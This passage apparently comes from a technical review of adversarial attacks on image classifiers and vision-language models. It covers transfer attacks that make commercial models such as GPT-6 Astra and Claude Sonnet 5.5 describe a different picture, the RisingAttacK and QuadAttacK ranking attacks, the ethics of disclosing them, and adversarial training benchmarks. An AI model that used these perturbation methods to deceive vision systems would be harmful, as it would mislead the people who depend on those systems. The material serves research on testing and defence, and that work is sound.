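Vision-language models, which use ordinary text to answer questions about pictures, are a harder target because the attacker wants a whole false description, not just a false label. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on commercial systems. The first picture in each of 100 pairs was altered so that a model shown it would describe the second.

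Their substitutes were four versions of CLIP, a type of network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The attack takes 300 steps to make the first picture's list resemble the second's, without changing any pixel value by more than 16/255. Each step averages the gradients from ten random crops of the picture. Zhao and colleagues added this averaging after noticing that two crops sharing most of their pixels could produce almost unrelated gradients. As a result, steps based on single crops kept changing direction.

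They then sent the altered pictures to the commercial models and had GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether each description matched the second picture. The figures below are success rates.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (2023), best of three substitutes | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| M-Attack (2025) | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60% | 61% | 97% |

A tester who had used only the 2023 attack would have thought all three models were nearly immune. Success also depends on the size of the perturbation. The new attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of the pairs for the GPT-6 models at 8/255, but no attack in the comparison exceeded 20% on those models at 4/255.

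With only 100 pairs, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In other tables of the same paper, the full attack scores 68% and 69% on Astra with what appear to be the same settings. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged descriptions that it had written itself. These problems are far too small to explain the gap between 2% and 60%, so the main finding holds. The attack was "black-box" in that it didn't query a target while making a picture, but Zhao and colleagues had chosen their four substitutes by checking which combinations worked on older commercial models.

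Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), the original M-Attack paper, claimed over 90% success against GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models of that time, whereas M-Attack now achieves 40% on Astra. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 67% of pairs with Claude 3.7 and on 97% with the newer Sonnet 5.5, although a different model judged the older results.

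An attack can also combine transfer with queries. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of a picture, ask a vision-language model to describe what remains, and concentrate the perturbation on the parts whose absence changes the description most. When they queried only a freely available model, the attack succeeded up to 93% of the time on commercial models. Querying the commercial target itself raised the best result to 97%.

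### What a defender gets, and where the search breaks down

A successful search gives the defender an image that the model gets wrong, which can be added to a test set or the training data. The gradient also shows which parts of the image most affect the model's output. If the score for "pedestrian" depends heavily on a patch of sky, the designers know that something went wrong in training. A search of the Carlini-Wagner type also gives an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the model, since it may have missed a smaller one.

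A search can also miss adversarial examples. One possible cause is a poor starting point. Small changes to the original picture may all seem useless, or they may lead only to a poor local optimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore restart the search from several random points near the original, no further away than the best adversarial example found so far. The extra computation is a minor drawback compared with the risk of trusting a model that isn't robust.

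**Flat gradients** are harder to notice. When a class has a probability of one in a million, changing its logit slightly moves that probability by only about a millionth, so a search that uses probabilities has almost no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner measured the effect on handwritten digits by trying two losses in an early version of their search, one that compared the probabilities of two classes and one that compared their logits. Against the hardest target classes, the first succeeded 18% of the time and the second 100%. Both were tested on the same network, so a tester using the first loss would have reported robustness that the network didn't have. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradients on purpose.

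A gradient can also be steep but point the wrong way because the loss measures the wrong thing. Suppose a system combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. A loss that considers only the classifier will lead the search to pictures that fool the classifier but that the detector rejects. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. Even a perfect optimiser could fail with it, so more computing power does not fix the problem. The tester has to write a loss that rises only when the attack on the whole system gets closer to success.

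The easiest failure to fix is running too few steps. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, 1,000 steps brought the search close to its best result 92% of the time, and they ran 10,000 to cover the remaining cases. Zhao and colleagues' attack did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, so no fixed number is enough for every method. A tester can check by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate still rises, the earlier result partly reflected the step limit.

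## RisingAttacK: an attack published before any defence against it

Most attacks on a classifier only have to change its top label. Tianfu Wu's group at North Carolina State University has spent several years on a harder goal, the ordered top-K attack, which Zhang and Wu introduced in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019). The attacker chooses a list of K wrong labels, and the attack succeeds only if the model's K highest-ranked labels match that list in order. RisingAttacK, from 2025, is the group's latest version. The group released the code with the paper, before developing a defence.

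### Dictating the ranking

Given one photograph of a redshank, a wading bird, ResNet-50 ranks "redshank" first, followed by four other shore birds. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, altered the photograph so that ResNet-50 ranked "mask" first, followed by "analog clock", "slide rule", "Siberian husky" and other unrelated labels. With 1,000 classes, an attacker can choose from about 994 million top-3 lists that leave out the true label, and from nearly 10^90 top-30 lists.

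Each list amounts to a set of inequalities between logits. In a model with five classes, the list 2, 3, 1 requires

z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄ and z₁ > z₅.

An attack on a model with 1,000 classes must satisfy 999 inequalities, whatever K is. With K = 1, the attacker can satisfy all of them by raising one logit high enough. With K = 30, 29 of them fix the order among the chosen labels, so raising one logit too far puts the labels in the wrong order.

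Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) explain in *QuadAttacK* why an attacker might want this much control. Suppose a hospital's software sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk, and an attacker wants to delay treatment for a patient at very high risk. If the attacker changes only the top label, "very high" may still appear second, between two low levels, and a doctor may notice. The list "moderate, low, minimal" looks like an ordinary result.

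This is plausible if somebody reads the whole ranking, but the group hasn't tested it. Its experiments used random lists such as "mask, analog clock, slide rule", which would look stranger to a doctor than a single wrong label. The 2025 paper also claims that security evaluations now recommend K > 1, but the NIST guide it cites is about differential privacy, which protects people's data by adding noise to published results. That is weak support for a claim about attacks on classifiers. The ordered attack is easier to justify as a demanding stress test, because an attack that can set 30 positions in a ranking shows that the model's second and third choices are no more trustworthy than its first.

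### QuadAttacK

Zhang and Wu's early methods expressed the target list as a loss and followed its gradient. Paniagua and colleagues found that this can put targets out of order when they were already in the right order. For example, the target list might be 2, 3, 1 when the model ranks the five classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are in the right order, and the main obstacle is class 4. One of the older losses pushes up all three targets without regard to their order, so the next step can produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.

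QuadAttacK keeps the inequalities as they are. A classifier's last layer computes the logits as a linear function of a list of features h, z = W·h + b, so the ranking inequalities are also linear in h, though far from linear in the pixels. At each step, QuadAttacK looks for the list of features closest to the picture's current ones that gives the target ranking. Minimising this squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The attack then takes one gradient step on the picture to bring its features closer to that solution.

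With K = 10 and 60 steps on ResNet-50, the better of the older methods succeeded in 10.0% of cases and QuadAttacK in 99.8%. With K = 20, the older methods failed completely and QuadAttacK succeeded in 25.5% of cases.

Its weakness is that it measures distance in features instead of pixels. The smallest change in features may not be the smallest change in pixels, which are what a person sees.

### How RisingAttacK moves the image

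RisingAttacK solves a similar problem directly in the pixels. Since the network isn't linear there, the attack replaces it at each step with a linear approximation that holds near the current picture:

z(x + d) ≈ z(x) + J·d.

Here d is a small change to the picture, and J, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes. The table has a row for each of the 1,000 logits and a column for each of the 150,528 input values, about 150 million numbers in all.

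To shrink the table, the attack keeps the K targets, the 5K strongest other classes, and a single smoothed maximum that stands in for the rest. For K = 30 this leaves 30 + 150 + 1 = 181 rows. Subtracting each row from the one above it gives a matrix A with 180 rows, which describe how each pixel changes the lead of one label over the next in the desired ranking. (Paniagua and colleagues call this matrix, with its signs reversed, the "adversarial Jacobian".) If g is the list of current leads, negative wherever the wrong label is ahead, the attack needs the smallest d for which

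g + A·d ≥ m,

where m is a small safety margin. As the paper writes them, these constraints also hold the strongest non-target classes in their current order, which the attacker doesn't need. The QuadAttacK paper had criticised an older method for a similar fault.

Suppose the target trails the leading label by 3, and the gradient of that gap has a Euclidean length of 6. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap follows the gradient and has an ℓ2 norm of 3/6 = 0.5. If a second gap of 2 must also be closed, and its gradient has the same length but is at right angles to the first, the perturbation needs a norm of √(0.5² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.60. It must be larger still if the two gradients partly oppose each other, which is why long lists generally need larger perturbations.

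With 180 inequalities, the attack uses a singular value decomposition, A = U·Σ·Vᵀ. The columns of V are patterns the size of the picture, all at right angles to each other. Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the ranking responds to each pattern. Only 180 patterns have any effect on the leads. A movement in any of the other 150,348 directions makes the perturbation larger without helping, at least in the linear approximation, so the attack drops them. It then has to find only 180 weights, ε, by solving a small quadratic program:

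minimise ‖ε‖² subject to g + U·Σ·ε ≥ m.

The change to the picture is the weighted sum of the 180 patterns.

The paper's own derivation instead multiplies both sides of the inequality by the transpose of U to simplify it. But U generally contains negative numbers, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the simplified problem is not equivalent to the original. The measured success rates don't depend on the derivation, because a case counts as a success only if the altered picture produces the right ranking.

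The solution often contains a few extreme pixel changes, perhaps where the linear approximation is poor, so the attack trims the largest 0.5%, about 750 values, to the size of the next largest. Until it finds a picture with the right ranking, the attack looks for the shortest move from the current picture, to reach that ranking quickly. It then looks for the solution closest to the original picture, to shrink the perturbation, but switches back if it goes too many steps without the right ranking. After each move, it computes the slopes again and repeats the procedure.

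### The test on four models

Paniagua and colleagues took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, one per class, all of which the four models under test classified correctly. Two of the models, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, are convolutional networks, and two, ViT-B and DEiT-B, are vision transformers. The group downloaded all four ready-trained and added no defence. For each value of K from 1 to 30, it tried five random target lists per picture, with 30 or 60 steps. These are the results for K = 30 and 60 steps, with the largest pixel change averaged over RisingAttacK's successes:

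| Model | QuadAttacK: success | RisingAttacK: success | RisingAttacK: largest change, in levels out of 255 | QuadAttacK: seconds per picture | RisingAttacK: seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 66.4% | 13 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0% | 40.7% | 27 | 4.5 | 20.3 |
| ViT-B | 32.7% | 95.3% | 22 | 5.2 | 43.4 |
| DEiT-B | 6.4% | 51.5% | 21 | 4.2 | 43.4 |

RisingAttacK is clearly better per step, but its steps are slow because it needs a row of slopes for every label it keeps. On ResNet-50, it needs seven rows at K = 1 and 181 at K = 30, where each picture takes 28 times as long. QuadAttacK could have run about 300 steps in the 17 seconds that RisingAttacK took. The extra steps would probably have helped, since doubling QuadAttacK's steps from 30 to 60 at K = 25 raised its success from 0.2% to 60.2%. The paper doesn't compare the two attacks on equal time, so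 it's unclear how much of RisingAttacK's lead at K = 30 would remain.

For shorter lists, RisingAttacK improves on QuadAttacK mainly by using smaller perturbations. With K = 20 on ResNet-50, both attacks succeeded in about 83% of cases, but RisingAttacK's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 3.7, compared with 10.1 for QuadAttacK. With K = 1, both almost always succeeded, and RisingAttacK was also faster, taking 0.6 seconds per picture compared with 5.3.

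Success also depended on the list. With K = 30 on DEiT-B, at least one of the five lists worked for 98.6% of the pictures, but all five worked for only 3.4%. The group then tried the labels that each model had ranked lowest for the original picture. These weren't consistently harder to bring to the top, even though they started furthest from it. RisingAttacK's success rate fell to 53.4% on ResNet-50 but rose on the other three models, reaching 98.5% on DEiT-B.

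You also can't tell how vulnerable a model is from its name. QuadAttacK's success rate on ResNet-50 was 25.5% in the 2023 paper and 83.4% in the 2025 paper, both times with K = 20 and 60 steps. For the 2025 paper, the group took the trained weights from a different library and drew new pictures and lists, and it may have changed other settings. ResNet-50 is a design that people have trained in many ways, so a success rate applies only to the weights that were tested.

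### A score above 1 for an attack that fails more often

To compare the attacks with a single number, Paniagua and colleagues propose a "figure of merit". It multiplies the ratio of the success rates by the average ratio of the perturbation sizes:

FoM = (S_R / S_Q) × ⅓ × (Q₁/R₁ + Q₂/R₂ + Q∞/R∞).

S is the success rate, the subscripts R and Q stand for RisingAttacK and QuadAttacK, and Q₁, R₁ and so on are the attacks' average ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A score above 1 means that RisingAttacK is better overall. On ViT-B, with K = 5 and 60 steps, the figures are:

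| Attack | Success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuadAttacK | 99.8% | 1,128 | 3.64 | 0.0288 |
| RisingAttacK | 57.1% | 293 | 1.17 | 0.0128 |

(The paper's tables seem to have the ℓ1 and ℓ2 headings exchanged. A perturbation's ℓ1 norm can never be smaller than its ℓ2 norm, and both of the group's earlier papers have the large numbers under ℓ1. The figure of merit comes out the same either way, since it averages all the ratios.)

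The size ratios are 3.86, 3.13 and 2.25, and their average is 3.08. The ratio of the success rates is 0.572, and 0.572 × 3.08 ≈ 1.76. By this measure, an attack that fails in 43% of cases is considerably better than one that almost never fails.

The figure of merit can favour a worse attack because sizes are averaged over successes only. If half the pictures in a test need a perturbation of size 1 and half need size 5, an attack that succeeds on all of them has an average size of 3. An attack that makes identical perturbations for the easy half and fails on the rest has an average size of 1. Its figure of merit against the complete attack is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, although it does nothing better. Paniagua and colleagues warn that sizes are comparable only when success rates are similar, but the figure of merit combines sizes and success rates even when the rates differ.

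Easy cases don't explain the whole difference on ViT-B. Even with only the easiest of the five lists counted for each picture, QuadAttacK's average ℓ2 norm was 3.25, nearly three times RisingAttacK's. On DEiT-B with K = 5, where both attacks succeeded in more than 99.8% of cases, RisingAttacK's average was 1.06 and QuadAttacK's was 3.40. So RisingAttacK does find smaller perturbations. But a defender can't get the chance of failure from the score, and the curves of success against perturbation size in the QuadAttacK paper were more useful for that.

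RisingAttacK succeeded on ViT-B in only 57.1% of cases with K = 5, but in 99.4% with K = 10. The lists for K = 5 were the first five entries of those for K = 10, so, apart from a few pictures whose true label was on a list, every success with ten labels is also a success with five. In roughly 42% of cases, therefore, the attack failed to find a top-5 perturbation with K = 5 but found one with K = 10. The lower success rate came from the attack's search, not from ViT-B's resistance to it. Anyone who wanted only the top five labels would have done better to use K = 10, and the average ℓ2 norm, 1.99, would still have been well below QuadAttacK's. More computation didn't help with K = 5 either, since success was 59.8% after 30 steps and 57.1% after 60.

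### From four downloads to "widely used" systems

NC State's press release claimed that RisingAttacK could manipulate "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". TechRadar's *Hackers could one day use novel visual techniques* repeated the claim. By October 2025, NC State was calling the four models the most common "on the market" and saying that medical imaging systems, autonomous vehicles and many robots use them.

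The paper doesn't survey what companies use. It tests research designs from 2016 to 2021, in versions trained on ImageNet. Many products may well contain networks derived from them, but a company normally retrains a network for its own task, and the ResNet-50 results above suggest how much a change of weights can matter. The group didn't attack a finished product such as a car or a hospital system. It had access to every weight of every model and edited image files directly.

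Transfer could narrow this gap. Paniagua and colleagues argue that stronger white-box attacks provide a foundation for stronger black-box ones, but they don't test whether RisingAttacK's pictures fool any model other than the one used to make them. In 2023, they reported that QuadAttacK's pictures did not transfer easily because the attack fits them to one network's features. RisingAttacK works in the pixels, so its pictures may transfer differently, but its perturbations are still based on slopes computed with one set of weights.

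The examples in the release go beyond what the experiments showed. Wu describes two pictures that look identical to people, but the AI recognises a car in only one of them. The tests support this for classifiers when the attack dictates a short list of classes. A driving system, however, usually finds cars with a detector that examines many regions of each video frame, and the paper doesn't test detectors. Wu also says that the attack can influence whether a system recognises any of the top 20 or 30 things it was trained to identify, such as a car, a pedestrian or a stop sign. The models tested had 1,000 classes, which didn't include pedestrians, and 20 or 30 was the length of the list that the attack dictated.

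Long lists also push the perturbation past the usual 8/255 limit. The average RisingAttacK perturbation stayed within the limit up to K = 20 on ResNet-50 and DEiT-B, K = 15 on ViT-B and K = 10 on DenseNet-121, but exceeded it on all four models at K = 30.

NC State also suggests that a hacker could install code on an X-ray machine to cause wrong diagnoses. Someone with that much access might find it easier to swap the image for another patient's or tamper with the result. A faint perturbation is useful mainly if a doctor will also look at the image and must not notice the change.

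NC State's description of the method is also loose. According to the university, the program first identifies all the visual features in an image and then works out which matter most for the goal. The attack actually computes patterns spread over the pixels, which need not be recognisable to anyone. It has no step that finds the wheels and windscreens a reader will imagine from NC State's description.

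### The defences left for later

Paniagua and colleagues suggest two defensive uses, which they leave for future work. A designer could look at the patterns with the largest singular values, to which the ranking is most sensitive, and strengthen the model against changes in those directions. The designer could also aim adversarial training, the subject of the next section, at the same patterns. The QuadAttacK paper similarly suggested building sensible class orders into training, so that a model learns which labels belong near each other.

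The idea has some appeal because 180 patterns are far easier to study than 150,528 values. But the patterns depend on the picture and the target list, and they change at every step of the search, so a designer can't compute them once and block them. They also take a long time to compute. At the 17 seconds per picture measured in the paper for K = 30, one pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures would take about 250 days, and training usually needs many passes. With K = 1 and 30 steps, a pass would take less than five days, which is feasible for a laboratory that can spread the work over many processors.

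As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a defence aimed specifically at RisingAttacK. In its October 2025 feature, NC State still described defence as a goal. Existing defences may still work against the attack, but the paper didn't test any. This was a missed opportunity, because RobustBench, the public benchmark that Paniagua and colleagues cite for the 8/255 limit, also offers defended models for download. Running the attack on even one would have shown whether a known defence forces it to make larger changes or stops it altogether.

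### Publishing before a remedy exists

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. This is not possible for a general weakness of neural networks, because there is no maker to tell and no repair to wait for.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, faced this problem in March 2020 when it published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method. It described the flaw as a "vulnerability in the algorithm" and knew of no specific practical solution. It notified no vendors because the note didn't concern any particular product. It added that companies tend not to disclose which learning algorithms they use, so outsiders can't easily tell who is affected. The severity rating form was almost empty and gave a base score of 0. CERT/CC advised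 training and testing models on adversarial examples and surrounding them with other protections, as with any software.

Three of the note's four authors and a colleague asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers that let everyone refer to the same software flaw. They found no clear line of communication between the researchers who discover attacks and the people who run the systems, and thought that identifiers might help to create one. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argued for applying established disclosure practices to AI. These proposals would improve communication about flaws but wouldn't provide a fix where none exists.

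One argument for publishing RisingAttacK is that Wu's group had no vendor to warn and might never have published if it had waited for a complete remedy. CERT/CC itself advises developers to test their models against known attacks and recommends free libraries of them, which exist because earlier researchers released their code. Publication also lets others check the results, including odd ones like the failures on ViT-B. Publishing the equations but not the code would have delayed a capable attacker by weeks at most and inconvenienced everyone else.

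Besides, the attack added little to what criminals could already do. Anyone with a model's weights could force a single wrong label with Carlini and Wagner's method from 2016, and QuadAttacK did so on ResNet-50 in more than 99.9% of cases. RisingAttacK changes the image less and controls more of the model's ranked labels, but being unable to set a classifier's thirtieth choice probably hasn't held back any criminals.

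On the other hand, free code lowers the skill an attacker needs, and no repair would make this code harmless. A company can patch ordinary software soon after a disclosure, but replacing a model means retraining it, which might not remove the weakness. Attackers who already have a model's weights can use the code at once, for instance when a company has built an open model into its product unchanged. Paniagua and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could misuse such an attack, for example to manipulate search results or recommendations. They answer that people should see the work as a tool for strengthening defences, but this hope does nothing to restrain readers who ignore it.

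Whether it was right to release RisingAttacK without a defence depends largely on how dangerous the attack is. If it could make a car on the road fail to detect a pedestrian, the release would be hard to justify. If it needs the model's weights and direct access to the image file, the release is easy to justify, but the publicity about cars and hospitals is not. The group was closer to the second view in 2023, when Paniagua and colleagues wrote that their focus on white-box attacks made the risk of misuse "less serious". The 2025 tests give no reason to change that assessment, so publishing the code was probably right and the press release was the weaker part of the disclosure.

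CSET's *Securing AI*, from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that a flaw in a model may not endanger a product, because attacks on machine learning tend not to account for practical obstacles such as gaining access, changing light, noisy data transmission and redundant sensors. CSET concludes that people who disclose such flaws should try harder to supply a working exploit. RisingAttacK's code is a working exploit against a model on a researcher's computer, but not against any product. If the group overcame those obstacles for one manufacturer's camera, the usual arrangement of warning the manufacturer before publication would make sense again, because the company would have time to add a second sensor or restrict access to the image feed.

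## Building a defence with a known attack, and without one

Paniagua and colleagues hope to use adversarial training, the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, against RisingAttacK's patterns. This training requires an attack, so it fits Wu's claim about attacking first. Other defences rely on a mathematical proof rather than an attack, so they are a harder test of the claim.

### Training against an attack

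In ordinary training, a program feeds the network a picture, computes the loss and adjusts the weights to lower it. In adversarial training, the program attacks the picture first and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered version. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the goal as

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the training pictures. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation for the current weights. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep this worst damage as small as possible over the whole training set.

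For each picture, the program typically starts from a random perturbation within the limit and takes seven or ten steps of projected gradient descent. It then updates the weights once, using the altered picture and its correct label. The program can't prepare the adversarial examples in advance, because every update changes the gradients the attack follows.

If training could always find the worst permitted perturbation of each training picture, a low total loss would mean that no permitted perturbation of those pictures does much harm to the network's performance. A real attack finds only some of the harmful perturbations, and training lowers the loss on those. Whether the network also improves on the rest depends on the attack.

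### The collapse of models trained on one step

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on their one-step attack in 2014. Stronger attacks with several steps later defeated the resulting models, and most researchers gave up on the idea. Wong and colleagues returned to it using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". They trained the same type of network with several versions of the inner attack, always with a limit of 8/255, and tested each network with 50 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starts.

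| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the 50-step attack | Training time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
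| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Two of the five networks got every attacked picture wrong, although the program had trained them on adversarial examples throughout. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, and it happens suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example in which a network improved normally until about the thirteenth pass through the training data. Its accuracy under a ten-step attack then dropped sharply, while its accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped, so anyone watching only the one-step accuracy would have thought the training was going better.

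Wong and colleagues suspect that the failed versions trained the network on too narrow a range of perturbations. A step of 8 levels from the original picture changes nearly every value by exactly 8, up or down, so training leaves out smaller changes such as 3 or 5. A step of 16 levels has the same result even from a random start between −8 and +8, because it takes every value to the limit or past it, and the program then trims the value back to the limit. With a step of 8 from a random start, only about half of the values end at the limit, and with a step of 10 about five in eight do. The rest end between the limits, which seems to be enough to prevent the collapse.

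*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how a network can learn to defeat a one-step attack without becoming robust. The attack follows the gradient at a single point, so the network can lower its training loss by changing that gradient until it no longer points towards damaging perturbations, which is much easier than resisting them. An attack that takes several steps and recomputes the gradient after each one still finds these perturbations.

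These explanations are compatible, but neither predicts exactly when a collapse will happen. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists half a dozen remedies, such as learned starting points and a penalty that keeps the gradients at the clean and the attacked picture similar, and concludes that none of them adequately explains the mechanism. Researchers are still working on the problem in 2026, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain one-step training among its comparisons to show whether other methods avoid the collapse.

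Wong and colleagues concluded that a defender doesn't need a strong attack during training. They had good evidence from handwritten digits, where the networks were small enough for a program to calculate their exact robustness. With a limit of 0.1, the program proved 96.8% of the answers safe for a network trained with one step from a random start, and 96.7% for one trained with 40 steps. This showed that the one-step network was robust and hadn't merely hidden its gradients. The conclusion holds less well on CIFAR-10, where training with seven steps gave 50.69%, against 46.06% for the best one-step version. The attack has to be varied enough to prevent a collapse, but a stronger one still helps beyond that.

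They reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes on one graphics card, while the original seven-step recipe took almost 83 hours. But most of that saving came from general tricks for faster training. With the same tricks, seven-step training reached 45% in 17 minutes.

### The best defended models

RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In its CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, the attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classifies 44.04% of the attacked pictures correctly. The top-ranked network, a large convolutional network from 2024, classifies 73.71% of the attacked pictures and 93.68% of the unaltered ones correctly.

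An entry listed just below the leader has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It is the leading network with an added operation called MeanSparse. When testers adapted the attack to that operation, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without it. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and with one for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to raise the score by one to two points, but lowered it slightly under the adapted attack.

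This matters for ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is usually 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the highest AutoAttack score as 62.12%, for a large vision transformer with MeanSparse added. If an adapted attack lowers this model's score as much as it lowered the others', its real score is about 59% or 60%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different transformer of the same size as first on RobustBench's ImageNet table, which suggests that the benchmark no longer counts the 62.12%. The best ImageNet classifiers withstand attack on about six pictures in ten, at half the perturbation allowed on CIFAR-10.

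### What the defence costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences usually report the defended model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, but not what the same model's accuracy would have been without the defence. Bunzel collected the missing figures for 186 defended models. The table below gives the best model for each test and the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, counting only models for which Bunzel found an undefended network of identical design.

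| Test | Best robust accuracy | That model's ordinary accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) | 95.51% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

The amount of accuracy lost depends heavily on the comparison. The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network in RobustBench's table, but that ordinary network is much smaller and had far fewer training pictures. The leader is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found, which scores 99.50%. On ImageNet, the best ordinary classifier scores 91.00%, 12.2 points above the defended one. The figures for networks of the same design are the fairest guide to how much accuracy the training itself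 takes away, though in two of the four tests they rest on only nine or ten models.

The classifier loses accuracy on ordinary pictures even if no one ever attacks it. A drop from 87% to 78.5% means about 65% more mistakes on those pictures. That may be worth it for a face login that criminals probe constantly, but it is harder to justify for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

### What it costs in computing, and where scaling stops

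The leading defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked why a decade of work on CIFAR-10 had reached only about 70% accuracy under attack. One possible reason was that nobody had used enough computing power.

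Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. Defended networks also need far more pictures than the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 provides for training, so the group used image generators to make more. The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, which took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks, varying the number of weights N, the number of training pictures D and the quality of the synthetic pictures. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, the main formula is

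L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Its fitted value is about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of roughly 90%. If E were close to zero, more computing power would eventually solve the problem.

The formulas showed that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million weights beat an earlier record holder with 267 million by about a percentage point when both were trained with the same amount of computing. But the formulas also predict that getting close to the 90% ceiling would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. That prediction extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable.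 Even if it is a thousand times too high, scaling up this method is not a practical way to solve CIFAR-10.

To find out what causes the ceiling, the group looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that its best network got wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled them. The researchers were right about 64% of the time on average, a quarter less often than on the unaltered versions. By the group's criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the object in the label. Some of these had become ambiguous, and in 39% of them the attack had changed the picture so that the network and most of the researchers gave it the same wrong label, for example by making a horse look like a different animal.

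So a limit of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the true label, at least on pictures this small. If the people had correctly labelled every picture that the network got right, their average over the whole test would have been 90.46%, very close to the ceiling in the formulas. Leaving out the 727 pictures raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

It is suggestive that the two figures are both 90%, but three members of the research team are a small sample. The human figure also depends on which network was attacked. A perturbation that fools an undefended network usually looks like faint noise and doesn't fool people, but one that fools a robust network often has to include part of another object. The invalid pictures are therefore partly a sign that the defence works. Because of them, a network could get a perfect score on this test only by giving labels that no longer match the pictures,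 so a perfect score would be a fault.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked this model first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2026, and Bunzel notes that the newest model anywhere on RobustBench dates from 2024. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, so this is weak evidence that progress has stopped, but it fits the prediction that further gains would be slow.

### Attacks that were not in the training

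The leading network was trained against ten steps of projected gradient descent, and never against AutoAttack. Networks trained this way score only about one point lower under AutoAttack than under a longer version of the attack used in training. Robustness carries over well to a new method of searching for changes that cause errors, as long as the changes stay within the same limit, but much less well to a different kind of change.

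Two linear models show why. Model A is the earlier one that random noise hardly affected, with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 for each of 150,528 values. Model B uses only 1,000 of the values, with weights of +0.15 or −0.15, and ignores the rest. Under the 8/255 rule, the best attack shifts either score by 4.7:

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.0314 ≈ 4.7.

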